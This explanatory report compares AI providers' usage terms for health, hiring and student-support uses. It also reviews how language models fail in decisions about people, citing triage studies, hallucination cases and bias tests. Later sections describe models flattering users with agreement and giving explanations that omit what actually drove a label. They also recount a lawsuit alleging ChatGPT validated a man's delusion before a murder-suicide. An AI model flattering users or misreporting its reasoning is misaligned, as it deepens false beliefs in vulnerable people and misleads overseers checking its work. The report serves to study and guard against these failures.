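OpenAI's terms of use for individual ChatGPT accounts are stricter. OpenAI forbids using output about a person in any way that could affect them legally or materially, such as in medical, employment or housing decisions, and makes no exception for human review. If the clinic's assistant broke down and a nurse pasted patients' messages into her own account to sort them, she would break the terms even if she checked every answer. She would probably also breach the patients' confidentiality.

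### Other providers and open models

As the previous section described, Cohere classes automated decisions about people in fields such as healthcare and employment as high-risk. Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services is similar but defines risk by its consequences. Customers may not let an application make decisions without appropriate human oversight if the application could have a consequential impact on someone's legal position, finances or life opportunities, or could cause physical or psychological injury. This rule is unusually relevant to the university because it covers psychological injury.

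Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk fields, unless a human supervises them. Google's additional terms for developers who use Gemini through an API have also ruled out clinical practice and medical advice. A clinic that wants to use Gemini should therefore first find out which Google contract covers its product.

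A deployer can also download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on its own machines. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids the unlicensed practice of professions such as medicine and law, but it doesn't require anyone to review individual outputs. Some other open-weight models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the software for. The deployer then has no provider's usage rules to follow and no provider monitors it for misuse, but patients face the same risk.

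### Sorting six uses

The table applies the 2026 terms to the clinic, the university and four other uses. Some answers depend on details that a deployer should raise with the provider in writing.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's assistant labels messages for a nurse | Yes, if a nurse reviews each label before it takes effect and patients know that AI is involved | Yes, with human review |
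| The university's chatbot talks with students about stress | Yes for education about stress; assessing or treating a condition needs qualified review | Yes, but a licensed professional must be involved if the advice requires a licence |
| An employer ranks job applicants by their CVs | Yes, with qualified review and notice to applicants | Yes, with human review |
| An insurer's system approves treatment that a doctor has ordered | Yes, without review if the approval is complete and the law permits it | Probably only with human review |
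| A chatbot tells a tenant how to respond to an eviction notice | Only if a qualified person reviews the advice before she receives it | Only with a licensed professional involved, if local law treats this as legal advice |
| A tool suggests whether to release a prisoner on parole | No, even with review | Only with human review, and with OpenAI's prior approval if it counts as law enforcement |

Small design changes can affect whether a use is allowed and on what conditions. Under Anthropic's terms, the tenant's chatbot could explain how eviction works in general without review, but it would need a reviewer if it used the date on her notice to tell her when to reply. The parole tool might also break another OpenAI rule, which bars using only profiling or personal traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

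Suppose the clinic wants the assistant to automatically tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. Under Anthropic's terms, this is medical advice based on an individual's symptoms, so a qualified person must review it first, but the patient could die while waiting for a nurse to do so. The clinic can avoid this conflict by showing every patient the emergency instructions before they type anything. It could also use a fixed rule that sends the instructions when a message contains certain words, since Anthropic exempts fixed rules if the model exercises no judgement about the individual.

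### The gap around wellbeing support

The medical area of Anthropic's policy includes "assessing, diagnosing, or treating a mental health condition". The policy exempts wellness content, such as education on sleep, stress, nutrition or exercise. Explaining to a student how stress affects sleep is therefore exempt. If she asks whether she is depressed and the chatbot evaluates her symptoms, it is assessing a condition, and a qualified person must review the answer first.

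Much supportive conversation fits neither category. Suppose a student writes that she has cried most nights since a break-up and doesn't know what to do. The chatbot replies that this sounds painful and asks whether she has a friend she could ring. The reply responds to her circumstances, so it isn't general education, but it doesn't diagnose or treat anything. Under the current terms, it probably needs no review, and the university need only make clear that students are talking to an AI system.

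Anthropic's June 2024 exemption covered wellness "advice", which fitted this conversation better than the 2026 wording, wellness "content", with education as the example. The change may have been meant only to tidy the text, but it weakens the case for a deployer that relied on the word "advice" to cover personal suggestions.

Whether a reply counts as a wellness tip or treatment can also depend on who receives it. A breathing exercise is a wellness tip for a student who is nervous about a presentation, but it begins to look like a treatment recommendation for one who has described weeks of panic attacks. The university has to keep the chatbot from assessing or treating students, and pass the student to a person when the conversation moves toward either. Having a counsellor approve each reply wouldn't work, because students won't wait 20 minutes for every answer at three in the morning.

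OpenAI's terms leave a similar gap, since writing a kind reply seldom requires a licence. The clause on high-stakes actions seems more relevant, but it is unclear how to apply it. The clause is meant to bring a human in, and an automatic alert to the counselling service already does that. Automatically classifying a student as safe and alerting nobody is more dangerous, but it leaves no action for anyone to review.

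Both providers also restrict software that infers emotions. OpenAI bars it in workplaces and educational settings, and Anthropic bars building or supporting it more generally. Both make an exception for medical or safety reasons, which should cover recognising that a message may be about suicide but probably not a weekly dashboard that shows academic departments which students seem unhappy.

The rules on self-harm raise another problem. Anthropic bans everyone who uses its models from soliciting methods of suicide, so a desperate student who asks the chatbot for one would be breaking the usage policy when she most needs help. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a briefing by an intellectual property firm, warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may be put at risk by its users' behaviour in this way. Anthropic probably wouldn't want to punish a university for such a message,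 but the university should ask before launch how Anthropic's monitoring will treat these conversations. Some first-year students are also under 18, and extra guidelines apply to products that serve minors.

None of these rules deals well with harm that builds up slowly, as when a chatbot's sympathy helps a student withdraw from her seminars over a term. So although Anthropic doesn't require review for wellness content, the university can't treat that exemption as evidence that the conversations are safe.

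### Why providers set these limits

Anthropic introduced its high-risk conditions in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), explaining that some decisions may have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. In 2026 the company put more weight on responsibility, saying that a qualified person should remain accountable for what is delivered or decided and that the individual should know AI was involved.

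OpenAI places its rule on high-stakes actions under the heading "Empower people", alongside bans on scams and manipulation. The stated principle there is that people should be able to make decisions about their own lives. The licensed-advice rule appears under the heading of protecting people. In its terms of use, OpenAI gives the further reason that output may not always be accurate and shouldn't replace professional advice.

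These reasons concern how an error affects someone and who answers for it, and have little to do with Aleph Alpha's claim that language models are not agents. The point about accuracy will weaken as models improve, and a deployer can test it on its own cases, but accountability will remain a problem because even a very accurate model can't be held liable. Neither company gives error rates in these policies to support its conditions, so a deployer can't tell from them how dangerous a particular use is.

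### The criticism that terms shift liability

Critics think providers are also protecting themselves. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that disclaimers about professional advice are one way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift liability to users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen quoted in the article, says users bear some of the responsibility because they should understand that the machine isn't their lawyer or doctor.

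The wording of the terms partly supports the critics. In June 2024, Anthropic made the business responsible for the accuracy of what it gave people, but the 2026 version makes the qualified person responsible. At the clinic, that person is a nurse who didn't choose the model, can't change it, and may have no say in how many labels she has to check in an hour. Her employer will usually still be legally liable, but the clinic shouldn't treat her signature as a substitute for its own testing.

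According to the changelog in OpenAI's usage policies, developers needed the company's approval for their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until November of that year. OpenAI then switched to monitoring for violations. A provider with many thousands of customers could hardly examine every product by hand, but as a result each deployer now has to decide for itself whether the policies allow its product.

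The criticism is stronger when the same companies sell health products. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps to ChatGPT and ask questions about them. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare that month for organisations such as hospitals and insurers. One of its advertised uses is prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Anthropic's 2026 exemption for favourable decisions removes the human review requirement for part of that work.

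The rules on licensed advice apply to OpenAI's customers. A start-up whose app read people's test results and gave them tailored medical advice would need a licensed professional, yet OpenAI offers its own product, ChatGPT Health, that people can ask about their test results directly. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health supports medical care rather than replacing it, and isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic's terms require a hospital that uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation to meet the review condition, like any other customer.

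After OpenAI updated its usage policy on 29 October 2025, viral posts claimed that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, listed the licensed-advice clause among the key changes. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reported that OpenAI executives said the model's behaviour hadn't changed and it could still give general information. The copy of the policy printed on 3 October already contained the clause, which supports the executives on the wording. But their reply also supports the critics, because if a rule against tailored advice doesn't change the chatbot's answers, it does more to settle who is to blame than to change what people read.

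The critics are probably right that limiting liability is part of the purpose, as it is of most commercial terms, but that doesn't make the conditions bad. The clinic, not Anthropic, decides who reviews the labels and how much time they get. The provider controls how it trains the model and when it replaces one version with another. A fair division would make each party responsible for what it controls, so terms that assign nearly everything to the deployer aren't fair. A contract between a clinic and a provider also usually can't take away the rights of a patient who never signed it. Plaintiffs in lawsuits over deaths have begun asking courts to decide how far providers are liable to people harmed by their models.

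### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act lists hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits and emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. For these, a deployer must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system, keep its logs and inform people when it helps make decisions about them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A clinic in the EU has more time, but it would be unwise to buy an assistant now that can't meet the duties later.

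Student support isn't on the EU's list, and a chatbot for everyday stress would normally fall outside the high-risk rules unless its maker gave it a medical purpose. The university must still make sure students know they are talking to an AI system.

In the United States, the FDA looks at what the software is for and who uses it. A tool that encourages a healthy lifestyle and makes no claims about disease is generally not regulated as a medical device. Software that supports clinical decisions can also be exempt, but only if it serves health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, among other criteria. An assistant that gives the nurse a label with no reasons would have trouble meeting that test. If it sent advice on symptoms straight to patients, it wouldn't qualify for the exemption. A chatbot whose maker intends it to treat depression is a medical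 device.

Illinois went further in August 2025 by prohibiting anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy are exempt. A university in Illinois would therefore have to be careful about what its chatbot does and how the university describes it.

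California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. A university's support chatbot that remembers a student from week to week could qualify, even if the university doesn't consider it a companion. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and must remind users they know are minors to take breaks. Someone injured by a violation can sue the operator for damages. In September 2026 California also adopted a law on firing decisions made by AI alone, so an employer there can't rely on its provider's terms alone.

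## How language models fail in decisions about people

Even if a clinic complies with the law and its provider's terms, its AI assistant can still send a patient who is struggling to breathe to the back of the queue. Language models make several kinds of mistakes about people, and these have different causes, so a test that catches one kind can miss the others.

### Invented facts and sources

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for their research. When the court questioned the cases, they submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists such incidents, but only those where a court decision discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference.

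Legal citations are easy for language models to imitate because they follow a fixed pattern of party names, court, volume and year, which appears many thousands of times in training data. But whether a particular case exists is an arbitrary fact that can't be inferred from the pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a classification problem: if a model can't distinguish true statements from plausible false ones, it will sometimes produce the false ones.

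Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep guessing after later training because most tests reward it. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so always guessing gives the best expected score. If a wrong answer lost three points, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. They therefore want to change how the leading benchmarks score uncertainty, instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

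Giving the model real documents reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the results to the model before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Vendors have since changed their products and models, so that result is dated. But in an April 2026 case about errors in a filing, a lawyer admitted to using CoCounsel, a research tool sold to lawyers, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026).

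A model can also misreport a document that exists. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases. Invented citations made up 53% of them, misdescriptions of real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. A program that only checked whether each cited case existed would miss nearly half of these errors.

By 10 October 2026, Charlotin had identified 2,184 cases worldwide, up from 1,455 in mid-May. The October total included 1,492 US cases, among which Vaquill counted 885 entries for people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The worldwide total can only grow, and it doesn't give an error rate because nobody knows how many people filed AI-assisted documents without a problem. Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of new cases worldwide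 fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Better models or more careful lawyers could explain the fall.

At the clinic, a summary might fail in the same way by mentioning a "history of asthma" that appears in neither the message nor the patient's record. To find such errors, the clinic should trace every factual statement in a sample of outputs to its source. A program can check that the source exists, but someone usually has to read it to see whether it supports the statement.

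### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Within days of ChatGPT Health's launch in January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results and vital signs. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as lack of insurance. They tested 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, which produced 960 answers.

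Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide the correct level of urgency for each vignette. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels in half of the vignettes and only one level in the rest.

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
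| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

News coverage focused on the bottom row, where ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 emergency answers. Those 64 answers covered only two conditions. According to the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, 28 of the 33 errors concerned a worsening asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. During peer review, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about these four conditions. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged 17% of emergency answers, so the under-triage rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

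In the asthma errors, the product recognised raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that it handled textbook emergencies correctly but struggled when there was an "element of time". A patient who can still talk but has been getting worse for 12 hours may need help sooner than his current condition suggests.

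Reassurance from family or friends also affected the advice. In the borderline cases, 13.3% of answers moved from the baseline level when the prompt included such a comment, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. However, 30 of the 32 answers that moved after a comment stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The researchers found no significant effect in the clear cases.

The product's crisis banner, which links to a US suicide and crisis line, was less predictable. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without objective findings, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal test results. Normal blood results don't make someone less likely to attempt suicide.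 A deployer that tested a safeguard only on short, plain messages would miss this failure.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study didn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold and was misleading about its real-world performance. According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company said it designed the tool for ongoing conversations, where people can add context and ask further questions. The test prompt required the tool to answer with one of four letters, even when it would normally have asked for more information.

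OpenAI is right that few patients write like this. A referee made the same criticism in the study's peer review file, and later remarked that the product seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper had first suggested. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people leave out symptoms when they describe their own illness, so real conversations are unlikely to go better. That is plausible, but a follow-up question could recover those symptoms. Neither argument shows how the product performs in real conversations.

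### Answers that change with the format

Researchers in Australia reran the test to see how much the prompt's instructions for answering had affected the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 original vignettes to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

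With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17% of their answers. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same patient-style messages with a single letter. All of the prose answers counted as errors advised the patient to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. Many also gave conditional advice, such as telling a diabetic patient to check her ketones and go to the emergency department if they were high. The judges, which were also language models, had to reduce this advice to one letter and chose the one for "24–48 hours".

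This weakens the claim that half of emergencies go unrecognised, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. The models produced new answers for each format, so the researchers can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. In an earlier version of their paper, they blamed the format alone, but they have since narrowed that claim. Overall, the newer models gave acceptable advice in 81.8% of answers to the original prompts, only slightly more than the 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions of the vignettes.

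In a separate experiment, the researchers asked five models about one asthma case, 25 times with answers in prose and 25 times with answers by letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers and in none of the letter answers. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 25 prose answers and in four of the letter answers. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

These differences are possible because everything in a prompt can influence the next token, including a list of options or a comment from the patient's husband. Training doesn't reliably teach a model which of these details should matter. A single-letter answer also can't include a caveat such as "unless it gets worse", which may be the most useful part of the advice.

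No output format was better in every case. Prose did better in the asthma experiment, but across the 60 vignettes, patient-style messages produced acceptable advice 84.4% of the time when the model answered with a letter and 78.7% when it answered in prose. The clinic's assistant has to return a label, and these results don't show whether asking for prose and converting it would be more accurate than asking for the label directly. The clinic needs to test the exact prompt and output format it will use, and test again if it changes either.

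The same prompt can produce different errors on different days. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, an older study from 2024, had ChatGPT sort 150 simulated messages from kidney patients by urgency. It sorted 93% correctly in each of two rounds. That overall score hid a change in the errors, because ChatGPT underestimated the urgency of four of the 50 emergencies in the first round and only one in the second.

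A deployer can test for this failure by sending the same case several times, then rewording it, reversing the order of the labels and adding an irrelevant detail. The answer should stay the same each time, because the medical facts haven't changed.

### Overconfidence

A model is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than its accuracy justifies. One likely cause is scoring rules that encourage guessing, because a correct guess stated as fact earns as many points as real knowledge. Preference training can make overconfidence worse if raters prefer firm answers.

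Checking how confident a model is doesn't reliably reveal these failures. Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt required ChatGPT Health to give a confidence between 0% and 100%, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues warn that such a figure also depends on the prompt. Another common method is to ask the same question many times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. In the asthma experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer all 25 times within each format, but the two formats produced opposite answers about whether the patient needed emergency care. This method would have indicated near-certainty in both answers.

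The clinic could detect overconfidence by checking how many of the labels that the assistant gave with, say, 95% confidence were correct. If only 80% were, the nurse would be giving too little attention to the labels that looked safest. Measuring calibration properly takes many cases, especially for rare emergencies.

### Different treatment by race, sex and other traits

Models learn from records of human decisions, including discriminatory ones, and can reproduce that discrimination. Deleting an applicant's race or sex from a form doesn't reliably prevent this, because a name, postcode or gap in employment can carry the same information.

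The ChatGPT Health test found no significant difference by race or sex. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the product under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of answers and white patients in 14.3%. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them, so the test can't rule out a serious disparity. Each group had only 112 answers, from 14 vignettes. A simple comparison of separate patients would need about 2,900 in each group to reliably detect a gap of 2.7 points, the difference observed here.

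In cases of diabetic ketoacidosis that included laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in four of eight answers and white patients in one of eight. These numbers are too small to establish discrimination, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The prompts also mentioned race only for Black patients, so the test compared stating a patient's race with leaving it out.

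Ramaswamy and colleagues note that earlier research did find effects of race and sex in general-purpose models, and suggest that ChatGPT Health may have safeguards those models lacked. Their data are too sparse to confirm an improvement.

In hiring, a small bias can have a large effect because an employer usually picks from the top of a ranking. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally qualified, their scores follow a bell curve, and the employer sets a cutoff for interviews that 5% of the first group pass. If the model lowers the second group's scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, only about 3.3% of that group get an interview, a third fewer. The employer may not notice this from the average scores, which are nearly the same. It would be more likely to notice if it gave the model the same CVs under different names and compared who made the shortlist.

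A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but it never learns whether those it refused would have. If the model wrongly turns down more applicants from one group, the repayment records won't show it. The lender can still run paired applications, but it may also need people to review a sample of refusals.

### A lean toward waiting or saying no

People often judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, and a model can learn this bias from what they write. Training for caution may strengthen the bias, because a rater can easily see the danger in "double the dose", while "wait and see" looks harmless even when waiting is dangerous. A model may also favour the word "no" whatever the question is.

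In the borderline vignettes where the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24 to 48 hours, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. Each choice was defensible, but the pattern means that borderline patients would usually be told to wait. The product also sent many people to a doctor when they could have stayed at home, so a preference for inaction doesn't fully explain its errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it tends toward the middle of the scale, perhaps because extreme cases are rare in the training data.

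The clinic can test for this by asking the model opposite questions about the same message. "Does this patient need to be seen today?" and "Can this patient safely wait until tomorrow?" should get opposite answers. If the model answers no to both, the wording is influencing the decision. The university should run the same test on its chatbot with "Should a counsellor be told?" and "Is it safe to tell nobody?"

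### Explanations that leave out the real cause

A nurse may not catch these errors by reading the model's reasons. The model generates its explanation as more text, and ordinary training doesn't check that text against the computation that produced the label. The explanation can therefore be medically sound and still leave out the factor that changed the decision.

In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, all the prompts gave the same medical facts. In some answers, ChatGPT Health wrote that ketoacidosis can worsen quickly and sent the patient to the emergency department. In others, it called the normal potassium and creatinine results reassuring and advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours. Both statements about the illness were accurate, but neither can explain why the advice differed, because both applied to every patient. The difference must have come from something else in the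 prompt or from the randomness with which models choose their words.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also describe a related study of small open-weight models, in which researchers examined the models' internal activity. Patterns associated with medical concepts were active while the models processed the patient's story, but inactive when they chose an answer letter. This suggests that a model can process the medical details and then choose an option partly for other reasons, though it doesn't prove that the models' explanations were false.

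The clinic can test an explanation by removing the fact it cites and running the message again. If the explanation for a "same-day" label cites a fever, but the assistant gives the same label without the fever, then the fever wasn't necessary, although another symptom might have been enough on its own. The clinic should also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the patient's name. If this repeatedly changes the label, the explanation has left out something that influenced it.

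### Comparison with professionals

Models have improved, and some of these failures are now less common. In 2023, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* tested two versions of ChatGPT on 37 emergency department patients. Version 3.5 gave unsafe advice in 41% of cases, and version 4.0 did so in 22%.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested much newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight, and Grok 4.1 eleven. The two studies used different cases and scoring, so the fall from 22% in the earlier study to 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 doesn't measure the rate of progress. With only 50 cases, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The differences between the three models are still a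 good reason for a deployer to test the one it plans to use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that leading models match or exceed experts on standardised evaluations, and ChatGPT Health's perfect score on the textbook emergencies is consistent with this. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the triage research, Ranji argues that the important test is real-world triage, where he thinks clinicians still perform better.

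Clinicians also disagree with one another, so some apparent model errors are disputes between doctors. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients whose emergencies ChatGPT Health missed, but the physician who audited Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results did not think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. On 15 disputed answers, that physician's advice fell within the original study's accepted range only six times. The researchers deliberately picked difficult cases, so this isn't a general rate of disagreement.

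People also make biased or careless decisions. People committed the discrimination that a model learns from hiring records, and a nurse may read the fortieth message less carefully than the first. It would therefore be unreasonable to reject a model for its mistakes if the existing process makes more. To compare the two, the clinic should give its nurses and the assistant the same messages and the same information, then have clinicians judge the labels without knowing whether a nurse or the assistant assigned them.

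### Why average accuracy does not settle it

Even if the assistant matches or beats the nurses in that comparison, it could still be the riskier choice. Its errors are more likely to be correlated, meaning that when it gets one case wrong, it tends to get similar cases wrong too.

A second check catches fewer errors when it tends to miss the same cases as the first. A nurse who missed 5% of 10,000 emergencies at random would miss 500. A second nurse with the same error rate who read all the messages independently would catch 475 of those, leaving 25. If a model also missed 5%, but always the same kind of asthma attack, a second run would miss all 500 again, and so would another clinic that used the same model. In practice, nurses miss some of the same cases because of their training, and models vary a little between runs, so the difference would be smaller.

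The same problem affects job applicants. If ten employers each independently reject 20% of good candidates, the chance that all ten reject a given good candidate is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model with the same instructions, and it gives the same result each time, the chance is one in five, even though each employer still rejects only 20% of good candidates.

Correlation also makes a test less informative than its size suggests. One of the referees pointed out that 960 answers from ChatGPT Health didn't amount to 960 separate tests, because most of the variations had little effect. Statisticians can estimate how many independent answers a set is worth:

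effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here, n is the total number of answers, m is the number for each vignette, and ρ measures how similar the answers to the same vignette are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For the 64 emergency answers, m is 16 and ρ is about 0.62, so the effective number of answers is 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62), or about six. This estimate is rough because there were only four vignettes, but with so small an effective number, neither the 52% rate for the evolving emergencies nor the perfect score for the textbook ones should be applied to emergencies in general.

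A deployer should therefore test many different cases, rather than many versions of a few, and examine the errors by condition and type of patient. An assistant that is 95% accurate overall may be wrong about nearly every patient with one uncommon illness. The clinic can correct a shared error everywhere at once by changing an instruction or adding a fixed rule, but a bad update from the provider could also change how the assistant labels every patient overnight.

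## How language models fail people who seek emotional support

Failures in emotional support are harder to find than labeling errors by the clinic's assistant, where someone can usually work out the correct label later. The student can receive only kind replies and still end up more isolated or more convinced of something false. Some of these failures come from qualities that also make a chatbot pleasant to talk to, such as its patience and its readiness to agree.

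### How many people this affects

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious trouble. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people using a total of more than 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
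| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes suicidal thoughts and indirect hints.

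OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new percentages. At the old rates, the two larger groups would each have grown to about 1.35 million users. This figure is rough, because OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improve. The signs are so rare that a small error in detecting them can change the totals a great deal.

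The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. Platformer points out that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, and the wider mental health crisis began before ChatGPT existed. The figures also leave out most ordinary support. For example, a student who talks to a chatbot about a break-up may show none of the three signs.

If 20,000 students used the university's chatbot every week and resembled ChatGPT's users, about 30 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The real number could be higher, since a service advertised for stress and low mood will attract students who are struggling. The university should expect such conversations from the first week.

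### How preference training favours agreement

Sycophancy can start with a slight preference among the people who rate a model's replies. Suppose raters compare pairs of replies that differ only in whether the model agrees with the user, and they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In a common form of preference training, the ideal result is

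new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here, r is the reward and β controls how close the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree about 98% of the time afterwards.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and real replies differ in many ways. But the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can make a model agree almost every time. The same procedure could also reduce agreement to about 2% if raters learned to spot flattery and chose the agreeing reply only 40% of the time.

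A model that nearly always disagreed would be no better. Raters need to reward agreement when the user is right, but in personal matters they often can't tell whether the user is right. If a student complains about her flatmate, both the rater and the model have only her side of the story.

Supportive conversation makes the problem worse because it calls for warmth, which is easy to confuse with agreement. Suppose the student writes that her tutor is trying to fail her. The chatbot could respond to how she feels by saying "That sounds exhausting", or endorse a claim it can't check by saying "He clearly has it in for you." She may prefer the second reply. If she then stops going to the tutor for help and does poorly, the rating data won't connect her result with that reply.

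Models can also learn prejudices about mental illness from their training text. A student who mentions schizophrenia might get a colder or warier reply than one who mentions depression, even if both only asked how to sleep better. The university can check for this by changing only the diagnosis in a message and comparing the replies.

### How agreement can reinforce a delusion

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite evidence against it. A chatbot can strengthen such a belief without supplying new evidence if the person treats its agreement as an independent opinion.

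Suppose a man thinks there's a 5% chance that his neighbours are spying on him. He asks a friend, who would say yes 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A yes from the friend multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and should raise his estimate to 19%. A yes from a chatbot that agrees 95% of the time in either case shouldn't change his estimate, because 0.95/0.95 is 1. But if he treats each yes from the chatbot as though it came from another friend as reliable as the first, his estimate will rise from 5% to 83% after three of them.

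People in a psychotic episode don't reason like this, and some delusions hardly respond to evidence. The example better fits the earlier stage, when someone has a suspicion and is still checking it. The chatbot may also treat its own earlier guesses as fact, as it could with the student who was tired of everything. Once it has agreed that the neighbours are acting strangely, continuing to agree fits the conversation better than suddenly expressing doubt.

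One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT did something similar with fatal results. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026), Soelberg's estate claims that ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy and validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. On 13 April 2026, a federal judge let the suit continue alongside a separate state case on behalf of Adams's estate because the two cases differed enough to run at the same time. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's delusions.

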